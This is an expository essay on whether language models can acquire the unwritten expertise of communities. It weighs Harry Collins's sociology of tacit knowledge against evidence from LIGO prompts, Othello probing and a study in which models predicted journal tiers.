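# Whether language models can reproduce the tacit expertise of a community

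## What a community knows and what a language model learns from its writing

Communities such as physicists, climbers, chess players and the regulars of an internet forum have knowledge that is partly unwritten. Members pick it up by talking to and working beside other members. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text, including a great deal written by members of such communities. They can write the way members do, but researchers disagree about how much of the members' expertise the models also acquire.

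A newcomer to a chess forum might ask, "My opponent keeps bringing the queen out to h5 on move two. Can I chase it away with my g-pawn?" Each side has so far pushed its king's pawn two squares. The right answer is to defend the e5 pawn with a knight first and push the g-pawn a move later. If Black pushes the g-pawn immediately, the queen takes the pawn on e5, giving check and attacking the rook in the corner, and Black loses the rook because the check has to be dealt with first. A fluent reply would still recommend the immediate push, on the grounds that an early queen is a target, that the pawn move gains a tempo (a free move, since the queen has to retreat) and that Black can then bring out the knights. Regulars do talk like that, and the advice is sound in many other positions.

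Sounding like a regular and being right are therefore different skills. A strong player who has never visited the forum may give the correct move in a tone that marks an outsider, while someone who matches the forum's tone may suggest a move that loses a rook. Newcomers can recognize the tone but cannot easily check the move, because they do not yet have the community's standards for judging an answer. A chess program can settle the question about the g-pawn, but not whether it is rude to play on when a queen down. A children's club and a league team may well answer that differently.

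Only some collections of people have knowledge of this sort. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, distinguishes groups from sets. People with brown hair are a set, because they don't have to learn anything to belong and an outsider could pass as one of them by lying. It is much harder to pass as a physicist when questioned by physicists. The imitation game uses this difficulty as a test, in which a member of a group questions a real member and a pretender.

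### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put or cannot put into words. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) pointed out that a cyclist keeps a bicycle upright without being able to say how, and may ride well while holding an entirely wrong theory of how it is done.

Polanyi distinguishes attending to a thing from relying on it, and argues that people cannot report what they rely on while attending to something else. A player at bat attends to the ball and relies on the feel of the bat, and a player who looks at the bat instead misses the stroke. Similarly, most people can pick out a familiar face at a glance, but any description they give would fit millions of others. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but cannot use them until they have practised at the bedside. In Polanyi's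 view, teaching does not refute the point, because an instruction always leaves a gap that the pupil has to bridge by an effort of intelligence. In bridging it, the pupil discovers something the teacher was unable to say.

Polanyi later condensed this into the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that the phrase is ambiguous. It may mean that people cannot tell everything they know at once, or that some of what they know can never be put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins, who has followed gravitational-wave physicists for some 45 years, deals with this ambiguity in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* by sorting tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, according to what keeps it from being put into words.

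Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but, for incidental reasons, haven't. They may be keeping a secret, or they may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins calls the second case "mismatched saliences", as when a friend gives perfect directions to the house but doesn't mention that the doorbell is broken. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) retells a case from the early days of a high-voltage gas laser. Builders who worked from circuit diagrams naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed because the wire up to the top electrode was too long. Builders who had spent time with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. This gave them a chance of success even if they didn't know why the position mattered. The explanation,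 the electrical inductance of the wire, became common knowledge only later.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) gives an older and more detailed list of reasons. Besides secrets and mismatched saliences, it includes things that must be shown or felt, habits whose importance neither teacher nor pupil notices, and abilities that people use without knowing how, such as forming a grammatical sentence. The list is based on the case of a Moscow group that measured how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses its energy. For about twenty years, no Western laboratory managed to repeat the measurement. A Glasgow team succeeded in 1999, after a visit to Moscow and two visits from a Moscow physicist who worked beside them at the apparatus.

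Somatic tacit knowledge is a physical skill that a person has but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks science can in principle describe it explicitly. Polanyi gave a formula for balancing, in which the rider steers into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α the angle of tilt. No human could ride by following that rule, but a robot with fast enough reactions might.

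Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Kiesling (2010), in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, quotes Collins's example, again of riding a bicycle but this time in traffic. The cyclist has to know what other road users expect and what a driver's glance means, and those conventions vary by country. Collins argues that nobody will be able to make this kind of knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future, though he adds that this is not a prophecy and that some genius may yet explain the social.

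The three kinds usually occur together in one activity. Collins argues that a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but that judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. The three kinds also feel the same to learners, who in every case have to spend time with people who have the knowledge. So when an outsider fails to grasp something, we can't tell from that alone whether the missing piece was impossible to write down or merely unwritten. The difference matters a good deal for language models, which learn from writing.

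Philosophers have contested Collins's scheme. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins confuses knowledge with the task it is knowledge of. If a robot's success at cycling makes cycling "less tacit", then a fact about a machine elsewhere changes the status of what a human rider knows. The objection applies to language models too, because on Collins's terms a model that performed a task would count as having made part of the knowledge explicit. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* denies that any tacit knowledge belongs to a group as such and proposes an account based on social capacities of understanding. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge, but uses the term in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which concerns a system's internal causal structure. A model could have tacit knowledge in that sense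 and still lack what a group's members learn from one another.

### Talking about a practice and carrying it out

Collins also distinguishes between two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to carry out a practice and add to it, as a rock climber or a physicist who builds detectors can. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) defines interactional expertise as the ability to converse expertly about a practical skill without being able to practise it. People learn it by immersion in the talk of practitioners. Collins's model is his own case, as a sociologist who can discuss gravitational waves with physicists but does no physics. The manager of a large laboratory also needs interactional expertise, to coordinate specialists whose jobs no one person could do. Most contributory experts need it too, to work with colleagues in other specialities.

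Interactional expertise requires sound judgements about a practice as well as the right vocabulary. Collins holds that, with enough immersion, an interactional expert's judgements can be as good as a practitioner's. A language model looks like a natural candidate for this expertise because it produces only talk, but the fluent reply about the g-pawn falls short of both interactional expertise and playing strength.

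### How a model comes to write like a member

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They collect text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token, given the ones before it. They then adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token the writer used. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, the loss for that token is about 0.7; at one in a hundred, it is about 4.6. Collins compares the result to the predictive text on a phone, extended to paragraphs.

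Training a model on forum text is close to teaching it to be a regular on the forum. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes a model that learned to produce each comment from the whole thread above it, using 1.5 billion comments from Reddit, a site made up of thousands of topical forums. The training loss has no term for chess or for truth. If such a model gives correct advice about the g-pawn, that is because the players who answered similar questions were mostly right, or because some grasp of the moves helps it predict the many games people have posted.

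The raw material is whatever text a community has produced that developers could train on or a model could look up. This mostly excludes speech at the club, voice chat during a game and messages in private channels. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one of the few model families whose developers publish all their data, with a first training stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens. According to *SwaFlow* (2026), which reuses that corpus, about 76% of it by weight consists of web pages from a general crawl, so a forum's threads, if included, are a few pages among billions. Developers also discard much of the available text before training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that for the previous generation, Olmo 2, they kept only the top tenth of an already filtered crawl, as ranked by an automatic quality classifier. Such a classifier could give a low rank to a thread written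 in abbreviations and half-sentences, however expert its writers are.

The filters for Reddit in an earlier open corpus were even blunter. *Dolma* (2024) lists filters that removed comments under 500 characters, comments with fewer than 3 votes, posts deleted by their authors or removed by moderators, and everything from 26,123 banned or adult forums. It justifies the vote threshold on the grounds that low-scoring comments tend to be deep in a thread or part of a heated exchange. But two regulars may finally sort out who is right deep in a thread. The best answer to the newcomer, "No, the queen takes on e5 and you lose the rook", is about fifty characters long, so the length filter would remove it. The developers of the 2020 chatbot went further with removed comments and also discarded every reply beneath them. Forums enforce their norms partly through moderators' removals, and data filtered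 this way contains neither the offence nor the reaction to it.

Other developers may filter their data differently, and Ettinger and colleagues note that the makers of leading open-weight models do not reveal their early training data. Later training stages can also reintroduce forum material in another form. A source called "Reddit To Flashcards" makes up 5.9% of the second-stage mix for Olmo 3. If the name is accurate, this source keeps the content of the threads as questions and answers but leaves out the back-and-forth between members.

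After a model has learned to predict text, developers use post-training to turn it into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues describe three steps. Developers first train the model on examples of good responses. They then give it pairs of responses, one better than the other, and shift its probabilities towards the better one. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Collins recounts that, in the version of this training that made ChatGPT usable, human raters ranked the model's responses, and developers used the rankings to build a second model that predicts what raters will prefer.

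Training on raters' preferences can lose community standards in a new way, because the raters are seldom members. They may well prefer a courteous, complete and confident reply to the forum's curt one, and when both replies in a pair are wrong, they still choose one. Automatic scoring helps when an answer can be checked, as in mathematics or with a chess move, but there is no such check for whether to resign against a friend.

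Many systems also retrieve pages when they answer a question. A search program finds text that matches the question and adds it to the model's input, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Retrieval can supply last week's rule change or a thread that was filtered out of the training data, but only from pages the search program can open, which excludes private servers and deleted posts. It also depends on the wording of the question, so Collins's mismatched salience is a problem here too. People who do not know what matters do not know what to search for, as with the newcomer who asked about chasing a queen and did not mention a rook.

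The prompt comes last. It contains the instructions that a user or company puts before the conversation, and it may assign the model a role, such as a long-standing member of the forum. Because every prediction depends on the preceding text, assigning this role makes the vocabulary and tone of regulars more probable. It may also draw out knowledge that a more generic prompt would leave unused. But it adds no facts about the game, so it can make a reply sound more like a member's without making it more likely to be right.

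None of these steps recovers what members never had a reason to write down. For example, regulars ignore certain kinds of posts without explaining why to one another, and those threads stay empty.

### Where the two sides part

Collins and Thorne argue that experts form much of their judgement by talking within closed groups. They say models cannot join these groups, so a model has only what the group has already written down. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* that experts' tacit knowledge is present in what they do, including the replies they write, so a model can infer it from examples even when the experts cannot explain it.

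Several questions divide them, and most are open to test:

- Can members of a community tell a model's answers from those of one of their own?
- Does a model that talks well about a particular game have the facts of that game right?
- Does a model that can explain a good move also play it?
- Does a model respond to a particular post as that forum would, or does it only resemble the forum on average?
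- Do better models close the gap, or does a living community keep producing new things that nobody has written down yet?
- What happens to newcomers, who cannot tell a right answer from a plausible one?

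## The case that unwritten knowledge stays out of reach

Collins's argument rests on four premises:

1. Knowledge belongs to groups, and individuals draw on it.
2. People acquire it by socialisation, which means growing up, training or working among a group's members.
3. New knowledge starts in conversation within small, closed groups.
4. Language models learn from what people later write down.

If these arguments are right, a model lacks whatever a group knows but has not yet written down. That includes much of the judgement members use to decide what deserves attention.

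Collins objects that language models learn only from public writing. The argument does not depend on their lacking a body or consciousness. He holds that in some senses "language contains practice", as his idea of interactional expertise implies, so a learner with only language could in principle do very well. He also credits language models with coming closer to human socialisation than any earlier kind of AI.

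### Groups within groups

Collins pictures society as a fractal, a shape whose parts resemble the whole, as in a cauliflower, whose florets are made of smaller florets. The top level of this "fractal model" contains abilities that nearly everyone in a society shares, such as speaking the native language, knowing what counts as clean or dirty, and telling truth from lies. The lower levels contain more specialised groups, each inside a larger one: scientists, then physicists, then the physicists who study gravitational waves. A chess forum would fit inside the wider group of chess players. At every level, people join a group by picking up tacit knowledge from its members, and an imitation game can test whether they have it.

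Collins compares a person to a molecule whose atoms are the many groups the person belongs to. He argues that how well people speak a language depends on the society around them. He thinks AI researchers pay too much attention to the brain, because most of what a brain does is extract knowledge from the groups around it.

Children learn to speak and acquire moral concepts at home. At school they learn to write and meet their first technical concepts. They learn specialist language and skills later, in higher education or an apprenticeship. According to Collins, a language model starts most of the way through the school stage and learns only from the internet. It misses the early years when, he speculates, children get their first idea of truth from parents who consistently call a rattle a rattle. It also lacks guidance on what to read. Scientists learn from colleagues which few papers matter,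 whereas Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, listed 503 items under Collins's name when his own list had about 250.

To show that consciousness is not the issue, Collins imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and who gets the whole internet but no family. He concludes that this child would form no stable picture of the world either. Nobody can run that experiment, and models separate mainstream from fringe opinion better than it would lead us to expect. Collins and Thorne asked nearly twenty models whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them rejected the claim, which still circulates widely. Collins and Thorne attribute this to the consensus in published writing or to corrections that developers made by hand. Either way, the models reproduced the scientific community's verdict without being socialised into that community, though an unpublished verdict is a harder test.

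### Why new knowledge starts in conversation

In Collins and Thorne's account, science begins with novel ideas that nobody has yet written about, moves through argument among experts, and ends in a consensus that fills journals and textbooks. Most novel ideas are useless, and experts weed those out largely by talking. Collins compares these groups of experts to families because they are small, their members know and trust one another, and they are careful about admitting strangers. He argues that they could not develop new concepts without that trust and a shared set of assumptions.

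Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as part of the conversation if the writers already know each other face to face. So some of the "spoken" knowledge in their argument is written down in private messages. A model lacks this knowledge because it has no access to the messages, not because nobody has put the knowledge into words.

How to build a TEA-laser (transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser) is an example of knowledge on its way into print. This gas laser has its capacitor mounted upside down. Whoever first mounted it that way was probably thinking about inductance, but a circuit diagram shows which parts connect, not how long the wires should be. A model trained on the diagrams of the time would presumably have recommended standing the capacitor on the bench, which left the wire too long.

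Collins and Thorne accept that a model trained today also has the explanation. But they argue that a field which is still advancing keeps producing new relational tacit knowledge, so a model that learns from text always lags behind. How much the lag matters depends on the field. They call some sciences, such as molecular biology, "hypernormal" because researchers there agree so fully on methods and assumptions that progress consists of solving many set puzzles. They see no reason why machines should not contribute to such research.

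### A paper that no physicist would study

The main evidence that experts rely on unwritten judgement comes from gravitational-wave physics. In *Rejecting knowledge claims*, Collins describes a paper that a physicist he calls "John Clapham" sent him in late 2010. Clapham argued that detectors such as LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, could never work. These detectors split a laser beam between two long arms at right angles and compare the returning light to see whether a passing wave has changed the length of one arm relative to the other. The light travels through a vacuum, and Clapham argued that the effect could appear only in a dielectric (an electrically insulating material, such as glass). If he was right, an international effort costing about a billion dollars could not succeed. LIGO had not yet detected a wave when he sent the paper, and did not do so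 until 2015.

On the surface, the paper looked like conventional physics. Clapham wrote from the physics department of an established university, the paper was published in a journal called *Progress in Physics*, and it had the usual equations and figures. One gravitational-wave physicist told Collins, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper."

Collins emailed the paper to twelve physicists in the field and told them he wanted to know what they did when they came across papers like it, not whether it was valid. Ten replied, of whom five were very senior, three were leading theorists and two were more junior but well established. None of them intended to study it further. Two had heard of the journal, one had heard of the author and nobody had heard of the paper. Collins considers ten replies enough because he was looking for a view shared by the whole group, and he recognised its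 tone after the first couple of replies. This reasoning assumes part of what the study is meant to show, though the unanimous refusal supports him.

Four of the physicists objected to how often Clapham cited himself and a few papers in the same journal or other obscure ones. Another looked through the journal's website and found the same small set of authors in most issues. One described the work as "only lightly coupled to the rest of reality". Several said that people had been attacking relativity for so long that another attack did not deserve their time. A senior theorist had ignored such papers "since the mid-1990s". Collins points out that this theorist had therefore kept considering them for decades after most colleagues stopped. Only one physicist claimed he could dismiss the paper on purely technical grounds, because it contradicted his earlier calculations. Collins replies that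 those calculations relied on premises Clapham disputed.

Collins condensed the replies into eight reasons, the first of which came from his own understanding of how scientists work. Collins and Thorne regard nearly all of them as tacit. The right-hand column below shows an estimate of how much of each one a model could recover from text.

| Reason for ignoring the paper | Could a model recover it from text? |
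|---|---|
| Training directs physicists' attention elsewhere | Partly. Citations show what physicists use, but not what they skip without comment. |
| Tacit aspects of style | Partly. A model can compare the style with that of many accepted papers, but may miss what physicists react to. |
| Never heard of the journal | Mostly. Mainstream papers seldom cite it, and its website sets out its hostility to orthodoxy. |
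| Never heard of the author | Partly. A lack of citations is visible, but not who is known by word of mouth. |
| Never met this article or a similar one by the author | Partly, for the same reason. |
| The author has little record of accomplishment | Mostly. The publications are public, though the standard for judging them is less so. |
| The journal and paper keep citing the same few people | Mostly. Anyone can count citations, but there is no agreed limit. |
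| Attacks on relativity are past their "sell-by date" | Yes. Physicists have written about relativity and its critics for a century. |

Collins could use only the last of these himself. He had never heard of the journal or the author either, but he could conclude nothing from this because he did not know which journals and authors a physicist should have heard of. A very experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw "no obvious red flags".

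A model has processed far more of the literature than either of them could read. Much of the evidence was also already on the web, where some of the respondents looked. One piece of it came close to being a published verdict. According to Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy*, moderators of arXiv, the server where physicists post their work before journals publish it, divert papers by professional physicists that they consider less worthy of attention into a category called "general physics". That category received about 30 papers a month, compared with around 3,500 for the specialist sections. Physicists understand what the label means, but the server did not explain it, so a member of the public would take it for an ordinary subject heading. Clapham had more than 50 papers on the server, and the latest 40 were all in general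 physics.

The community's opinion of Clapham was therefore public, but in a form outsiders could not interpret. Collins and colleagues have since explained in print how to interpret it. A model trained on their article could apply that explanation to the next such author, at least until the moderators change their practice.

Simple programs have reproduced some of the same judgement by accident. *Automating the Horae* (2016) describes a program that arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, used to sort submissions by subject. It is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each technical word in a paper as separate evidence and finds the subject that makes those words most probable. Occasionally the program could not place a paper in any subject, and Ginsparg noticed that these tended to be fringe papers. But according to the science magazine Nautilus, arXiv's filters and human moderators sometimes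 screen out credible ideas too.

In *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge*, Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo (2016) ran four papers through arXiv's automated filters. They found that the filters are good at catching fringe topics but cannot fully acquire "Domain-Specific Discrimination", the specialist's sense of which claims are controversial or out of date. The test is weak evidence about current systems because it used only four papers and the filters were far simpler than a language model.

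Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" the physicists' criteria, since fringe journals and detectors without a vacuum may be statistically improbable in the published literature. But they argue that physicists would not accept improbability as a substitute for relevance, because it would rule out radical innovations along with crank papers. Physicists sometimes consider a strange idea, especially when it comes from someone they respect. The search for gravitational waves grew out of Joseph Weber's claims to have detected them with a fairly cheap apparatus, which other physicists eventually disbelieved. They still examined two of his later unorthodox claims, one because it threatened LIGO's funding and one because neutrino physicists were willing to consider it, but they ignored a paper he published in 1996.

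This reply works against a system that ranks papers by how unusual they are, but a language model could also take account of Weber's reputation and the dispute over funding, both of which are now on record. The physicists' own shortcuts carry a similar risk. One of Collins's respondents mentioned, unprompted, "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein". The most direct test would be to give a model a new paper like Clapham's and compare its response with the physicists', but Collins and Thorne do not report such a test.

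### Two questions about LIGO

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) offer some direct evidence in *Large language models eroding science understanding*. They gave panels of models two prompts about gravitational waves, both written by Collins, who is not a physicist. They do not say which models they used, how many there were or when they ran the tests.

One prompt was about whether interferometers can detect a symmetrical "breathing" wave. An ordinary gravitational wave stretches space in one direction while squeezing it at right angles, so one arm of the detector lengthens as the other shortens. A breathing wave would stretch and squeeze both directions together. If it came from directly overhead, both arms would change equally and the detector would register nothing, but from most other directions the arms would change by different amounts.

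The models' answers were bland. Most of them described how LIGO-type detectors work, and some said that such a wave would be undetectable. Others made suggestions that Collins and colleagues call bizarre and attribute to a lack of experience with the experiment. People who work with these detectors know that they cannot turn them to face a source or predict when a wave will arrive or where it will come from.

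The other prompt stated that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling together, and asked for a write-up suitable for a physics journal. Only one or two of the models pointed out that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None pointed out that the gravitational waves from a pair with such a heavy black hole would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect.

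By a standard estimate, two such objects about to plunge together emit waves at roughly 4,400/M hertz, where M is their total mass in solar masses. For a total of 1,010, this gives a little over 4 hertz, and LIGO detects very little below about 10. Collins and colleagues point out that the template bank, the library of predicted signals that analysts compare with LIGO's data to work out the masses, contains no signal that low.

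These are real failures, but they may have little to do with tacit knowledge. The limit on neutron stars and the frequency estimate are textbook material, and LIGO has published its frequency range, so the written record contained enough for the models to flag the problem. The prompt also asked for a write-up, not an opinion on whether the detection was plausible. Physicists would presumably have objected, but Collins and colleagues report no physicists' answers for comparison. They acknowledge that writing the prompts took a good deal of expertise and that the failures are perhaps not so surprising. They do not name the models, so readers cannot tell whether newer ones do better.

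The same researchers found far fewer problems with settled knowledge. They asked the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 eleven basic questions about gravitational waves and the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. Its answers served as a comparison for chatbots the researchers had deliberately built on fringe papers. Two physicists marked every answer between 6 and 10 out of 10. These results fit Collins's premises, since physicists have written a great deal about both gravitational waves and the constant.

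In June 2026, Collins, Thorne and two co-authors also published a classification of 13 kinds of model failure, which they trace to where models get their information. Six are simple technical mistakes, four concern the way models interact with people, and three concern reflexivity, or how well a speaker assesses what they know before making a claim. According to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), people acquire a "classroom sensibility" early in life, which tells them when evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty. Models instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis.

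The response imperative could explain why the models wrote up an impossible detection. A physicist asked by a colleague to do the same would probably reply with a question. But if the response imperative is the cause, the models lacked a general habit that people learn at school, not something peculiar to gravitational-wave physicists. Developers might be able to train a model to question doubtful premises without access to a closed group.

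### How models learn and what they can do

Most of Collins's argument concerns how models learn. Collins and Thorne say they are comparing how humans and models acquire their abilities, and they allow that a model may reach a human-like result by other means. Similarly, according to an article in Scientific American, models often match human responses "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". Someone could accept all of this and still expect a model to give the same answer as a physicist.

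Collins and Thorne also conclude that models should fail where experts have not yet written anything. They support this mainly with altered versions of a well-known puzzle, the Monty Hall problem, and with the claim that models improve because human writing does. Models learn differently from people, but that alone does not establish the conclusion, as Collins's own account of computer chess illustrates. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that grandmasters take in the board as a whole, in a way nobody can fully explain, and predicted that no computer would ever beat one. Computers won by calculation, looking only slightly further ahead than they had before. But chess has fully defined rules, and there is no comparable calculation for predicting which papers physicists will ignore. The example therefore shows that a machine can sometimes reach an expert's results by a different method,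 but not that it can do so in every community.

Collins defends Dreyfus because his mistaken prediction helped people understand how chess computers differ from human players, and he wants his own critics to treat him the same way. When a referee objected that a newer version of ChatGPT no longer invented books under Collins's name, Collins replied that an improvement would be informative only if someone could explain the mechanism behind it. In his view, outside critics should keep arguing that machines will "never" manage a task without some particular ability, and everyone learns something if the critics turn out to be wrong. This policy is sensible for studying human intelligence but less useful to newcomers to a chess forum, who need to know whether the advice about the g-pawn is right, whatever process produced it.

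Collins and Thorne concede the most about speech. They expect models to be able to learn from it soon, if they cannot already, and accept that this could give models more of the tacit knowledge that science depends on, but they foresee two difficulties. Scientists control who takes part in their conversations, and nobody would have that control over a model that absorbed speech from everywhere. A model placed inside a single group would avoid this problem, but it would lack the general apprenticeship in physics that the members had before they joined. Collins also lacks that apprenticeship, and after nearly forty years among gravitational-wave physicists he could use only one of the eight reasons.

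Both difficulties concern haphazard exposure. They would matter less for a model that first trained on a carefully ordered physics course and then followed one laboratory's meetings for several years, although the physicists would have to agree to this. Collins and Thorne welcome the possibility and suggest that researchers could vary what a model hears, and in what order, and so run experiments on socialisation that would be unethical with human subjects.

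## The case that enough text carries the expertise

The opposing case starts from Collins's own claim that language contains practice, so a learner with only language could in principle do very well. It adds that members of a community leave traces of their judgement in their replies and decisions, and a model trained on enough of these traces may pick up rules that no member has stated.

### Learning a practice from talk

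*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) starts from the "separation principle", which holds that a community needs both its practices and its talk to arrive at its understanding of the world, but an individual can acquire that understanding from the talk alone. Collins and Evans use "understanding" to mean what a person can show in conversation rather than in performance. They also count language as a social skill full of tacit knowledge, so learning it involves far more than words and grammar.

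The principle came out of an argument about computers. Dreyfus held that a computer could not be intelligent without a body. The AI pioneer Douglas Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins sided with Lenat, arguing that Dreyfus had confused an individual's body with the bodies of the group. He thought that if a lion cub could converse at all, people could raise it to talk about chairs as people do, even though a lion's knees do not bend the right way for sitting on a chair.

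Collins and Evans also proposed a "strong interactional hypothesis", which holds that in any test involving language alone, a person with only interactional expertise can in principle do as well as a full practitioner. They did not really believe it, and ran imitation games with blind people to find where it failed, but to their surprise they found no such point. They admit that the hypothesis is hard to test, because a pass supports it only if the person learned purely from language, and a failure counts against it only if the person had every chance to learn. A model trained only on text meets the first condition better than any human subject, but Collins disputes whether it meets the second.

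Collins never concluded that a computer could do this, because he thought computers could not be socialised. He has since qualified the Madeleine example by pointing out that she had a human brain, which evolved in a species with human bodies, an advantage a computer lacks. Neither objection depends on what the individual learner's body can do. The disagreement is about whether training on text can do for a model what socialisation does for a person with a human brain.

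### Picking up a rule from examples

The board game Othello offers a small example of how text can convey a rule without stating it. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and every move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a language model trained only on lists of moves, in which each token names a square, without the rules or any image of the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the model still predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy and tracks the position internally. Researchers detect this tracking with a probe, a simple program they train to read the position from the model's internal numbers. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports a similar result for a model trained on 16 million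 human chess games, which chooses a legal move 99.8% of the time.

A legal move can still be a bad one, such as pushing the g-pawn and losing a rook. A high score for legal moves can also exaggerate how much of a rule the model has learned. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with an imaginary game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that is not full. A model that picks columns at random, ignoring the position, would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

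Vafa and colleagues then trained models on taxi journeys in Manhattan, written out as turn-by-turn directions. The models almost always chose a possible turn and usually found the shortest route. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions looked little like Manhattan and included streets at physically impossible angles. The models' route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours. The researchers also devised stricter tests of whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same position, and different ones after sequences that lead to different positions. An Othello model trained on championship games did far worse on these tests than its legal moves would suggest, while one trained on randomly generated games scored close to perfect.

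Forum threads may be better training material than records of experts at work for positions that experts avoid, because beginners often ask about them. In chess, strong players seldom push the g-pawn in reply to an early queen attack, so their games contain little about what happens next. Beginners do push it, and forum regulars explain to them why it loses. *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) supports this with a controlled experiment in which models trained on traces of interaction coped better with situations that an expert acting alone would seldom meet.

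### What "tacit" means inside a model

Vafa and colleagues' results raise the question of when a model has a rule and when it merely behaves as if it had one. Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge, which Budding applies to language models, is meant to distinguish the two. Davies defines tacit knowledge as rules that a system represents implicitly and that cause its behaviour. A system whose behaviour just happens to fit a rule therefore doesn't have tacit knowledge of it. The definition doesn't require the system to look up a stored statement of the rule, which would be explicit knowledge.

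Davies sets three conditions, which Budding illustrates with a network that names the city where a landmark stands:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs must stand for something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- Causal systematicity: one internal mechanism must handle all the inputs that concern the same fact. A network that had memorised each sentence about the tower separately would fail.
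- Syntactic structure: those inputs must share some property that sends them to the same mechanism.

Davies thought neural networks fail the last condition because they represent a word slightly differently in each context, such as "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that language models turn words into lists of numbers, with similar meanings close together, and that this closeness is enough for the models to process related inputs in the same way. This relaxes Davies's condition, so someone who accepts the original could still deny that the result is tacit knowledge.

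The evidence for causal systematicity comes from a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in another city. The model then gave the new location even when the prompt was worded differently, and most unrelated facts stayed the same. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the edit would have changed only one answer. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to other wordings, or changed unrelated answers. Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well, so the original experiment may not have found where the model stores the fact.

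Every guidebook gives the location of the Eiffel Tower, so in Collins's terms it is explicit knowledge. It can still be tacit in Davies's sense, which concerns how a single system stores a rule, whereas Collins asks whether a group has put its knowledge into words. Budding's argument is therefore compatible with Collins's, but it removes one possible obstacle, since it suggests that a model can acquire a rule nobody programmed into it. To test whether this extends to the kind of knowledge Collins describes, researchers need a community that applies a standard it has never fully written down.

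### Predicting where a field will publish

Editors and reviewers at academic journals decide every day which ideas deserve attention, but find it hard to say exactly how they decide. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on those decisions without giving them the criteria.

The researchers reduced each published article to a short pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, and removed the methods, results, authors and journal. Specialists sorted the journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". The researchers then trained a model to read a pitch and predict only the tier of the journal that had published the article. For management research, the training set had 4,479 pairs of pitches and tiers. They tested the model on 120 pitches from newer articles, 30 from each tier,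 so guessing would score 25%.

The best model, the small Qwen3-4B, got 59.2% right. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2% individually, and their majority vote was right for 41.6% of the 89 pitches where they had a clear majority. In seven other social sciences, the best scores ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Gong and colleagues conclude that their method makes what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge accessible to computers.

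The comparison with the editors is not quite fair, because the model was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the editors had to judge pitches without the methods and results that normally help decide where an article appears. The score also measures how well someone predicts the journal's tier, not how good the idea is. A model could do well by learning which topics and theories each tier favours. Gong and colleagues think such surface cues are an unlikely explanation because the same models scored close to chance before this training, but the models had not yet been given examples of which cues went with which tier. When the researchers shortened the pitches further, a larger model fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, while a smaller one fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so at least the smaller one had relied heavily on the wording.

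Even so, knowing what the leading journals like is part of an academic's expertise, and the model learned some of it without being given explicit rules. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason in words before choosing a tier, but this did not help, and the model reached only 40.3%. This would be expected if the standard is hard to put into words, although the researchers tried only one such set-up.

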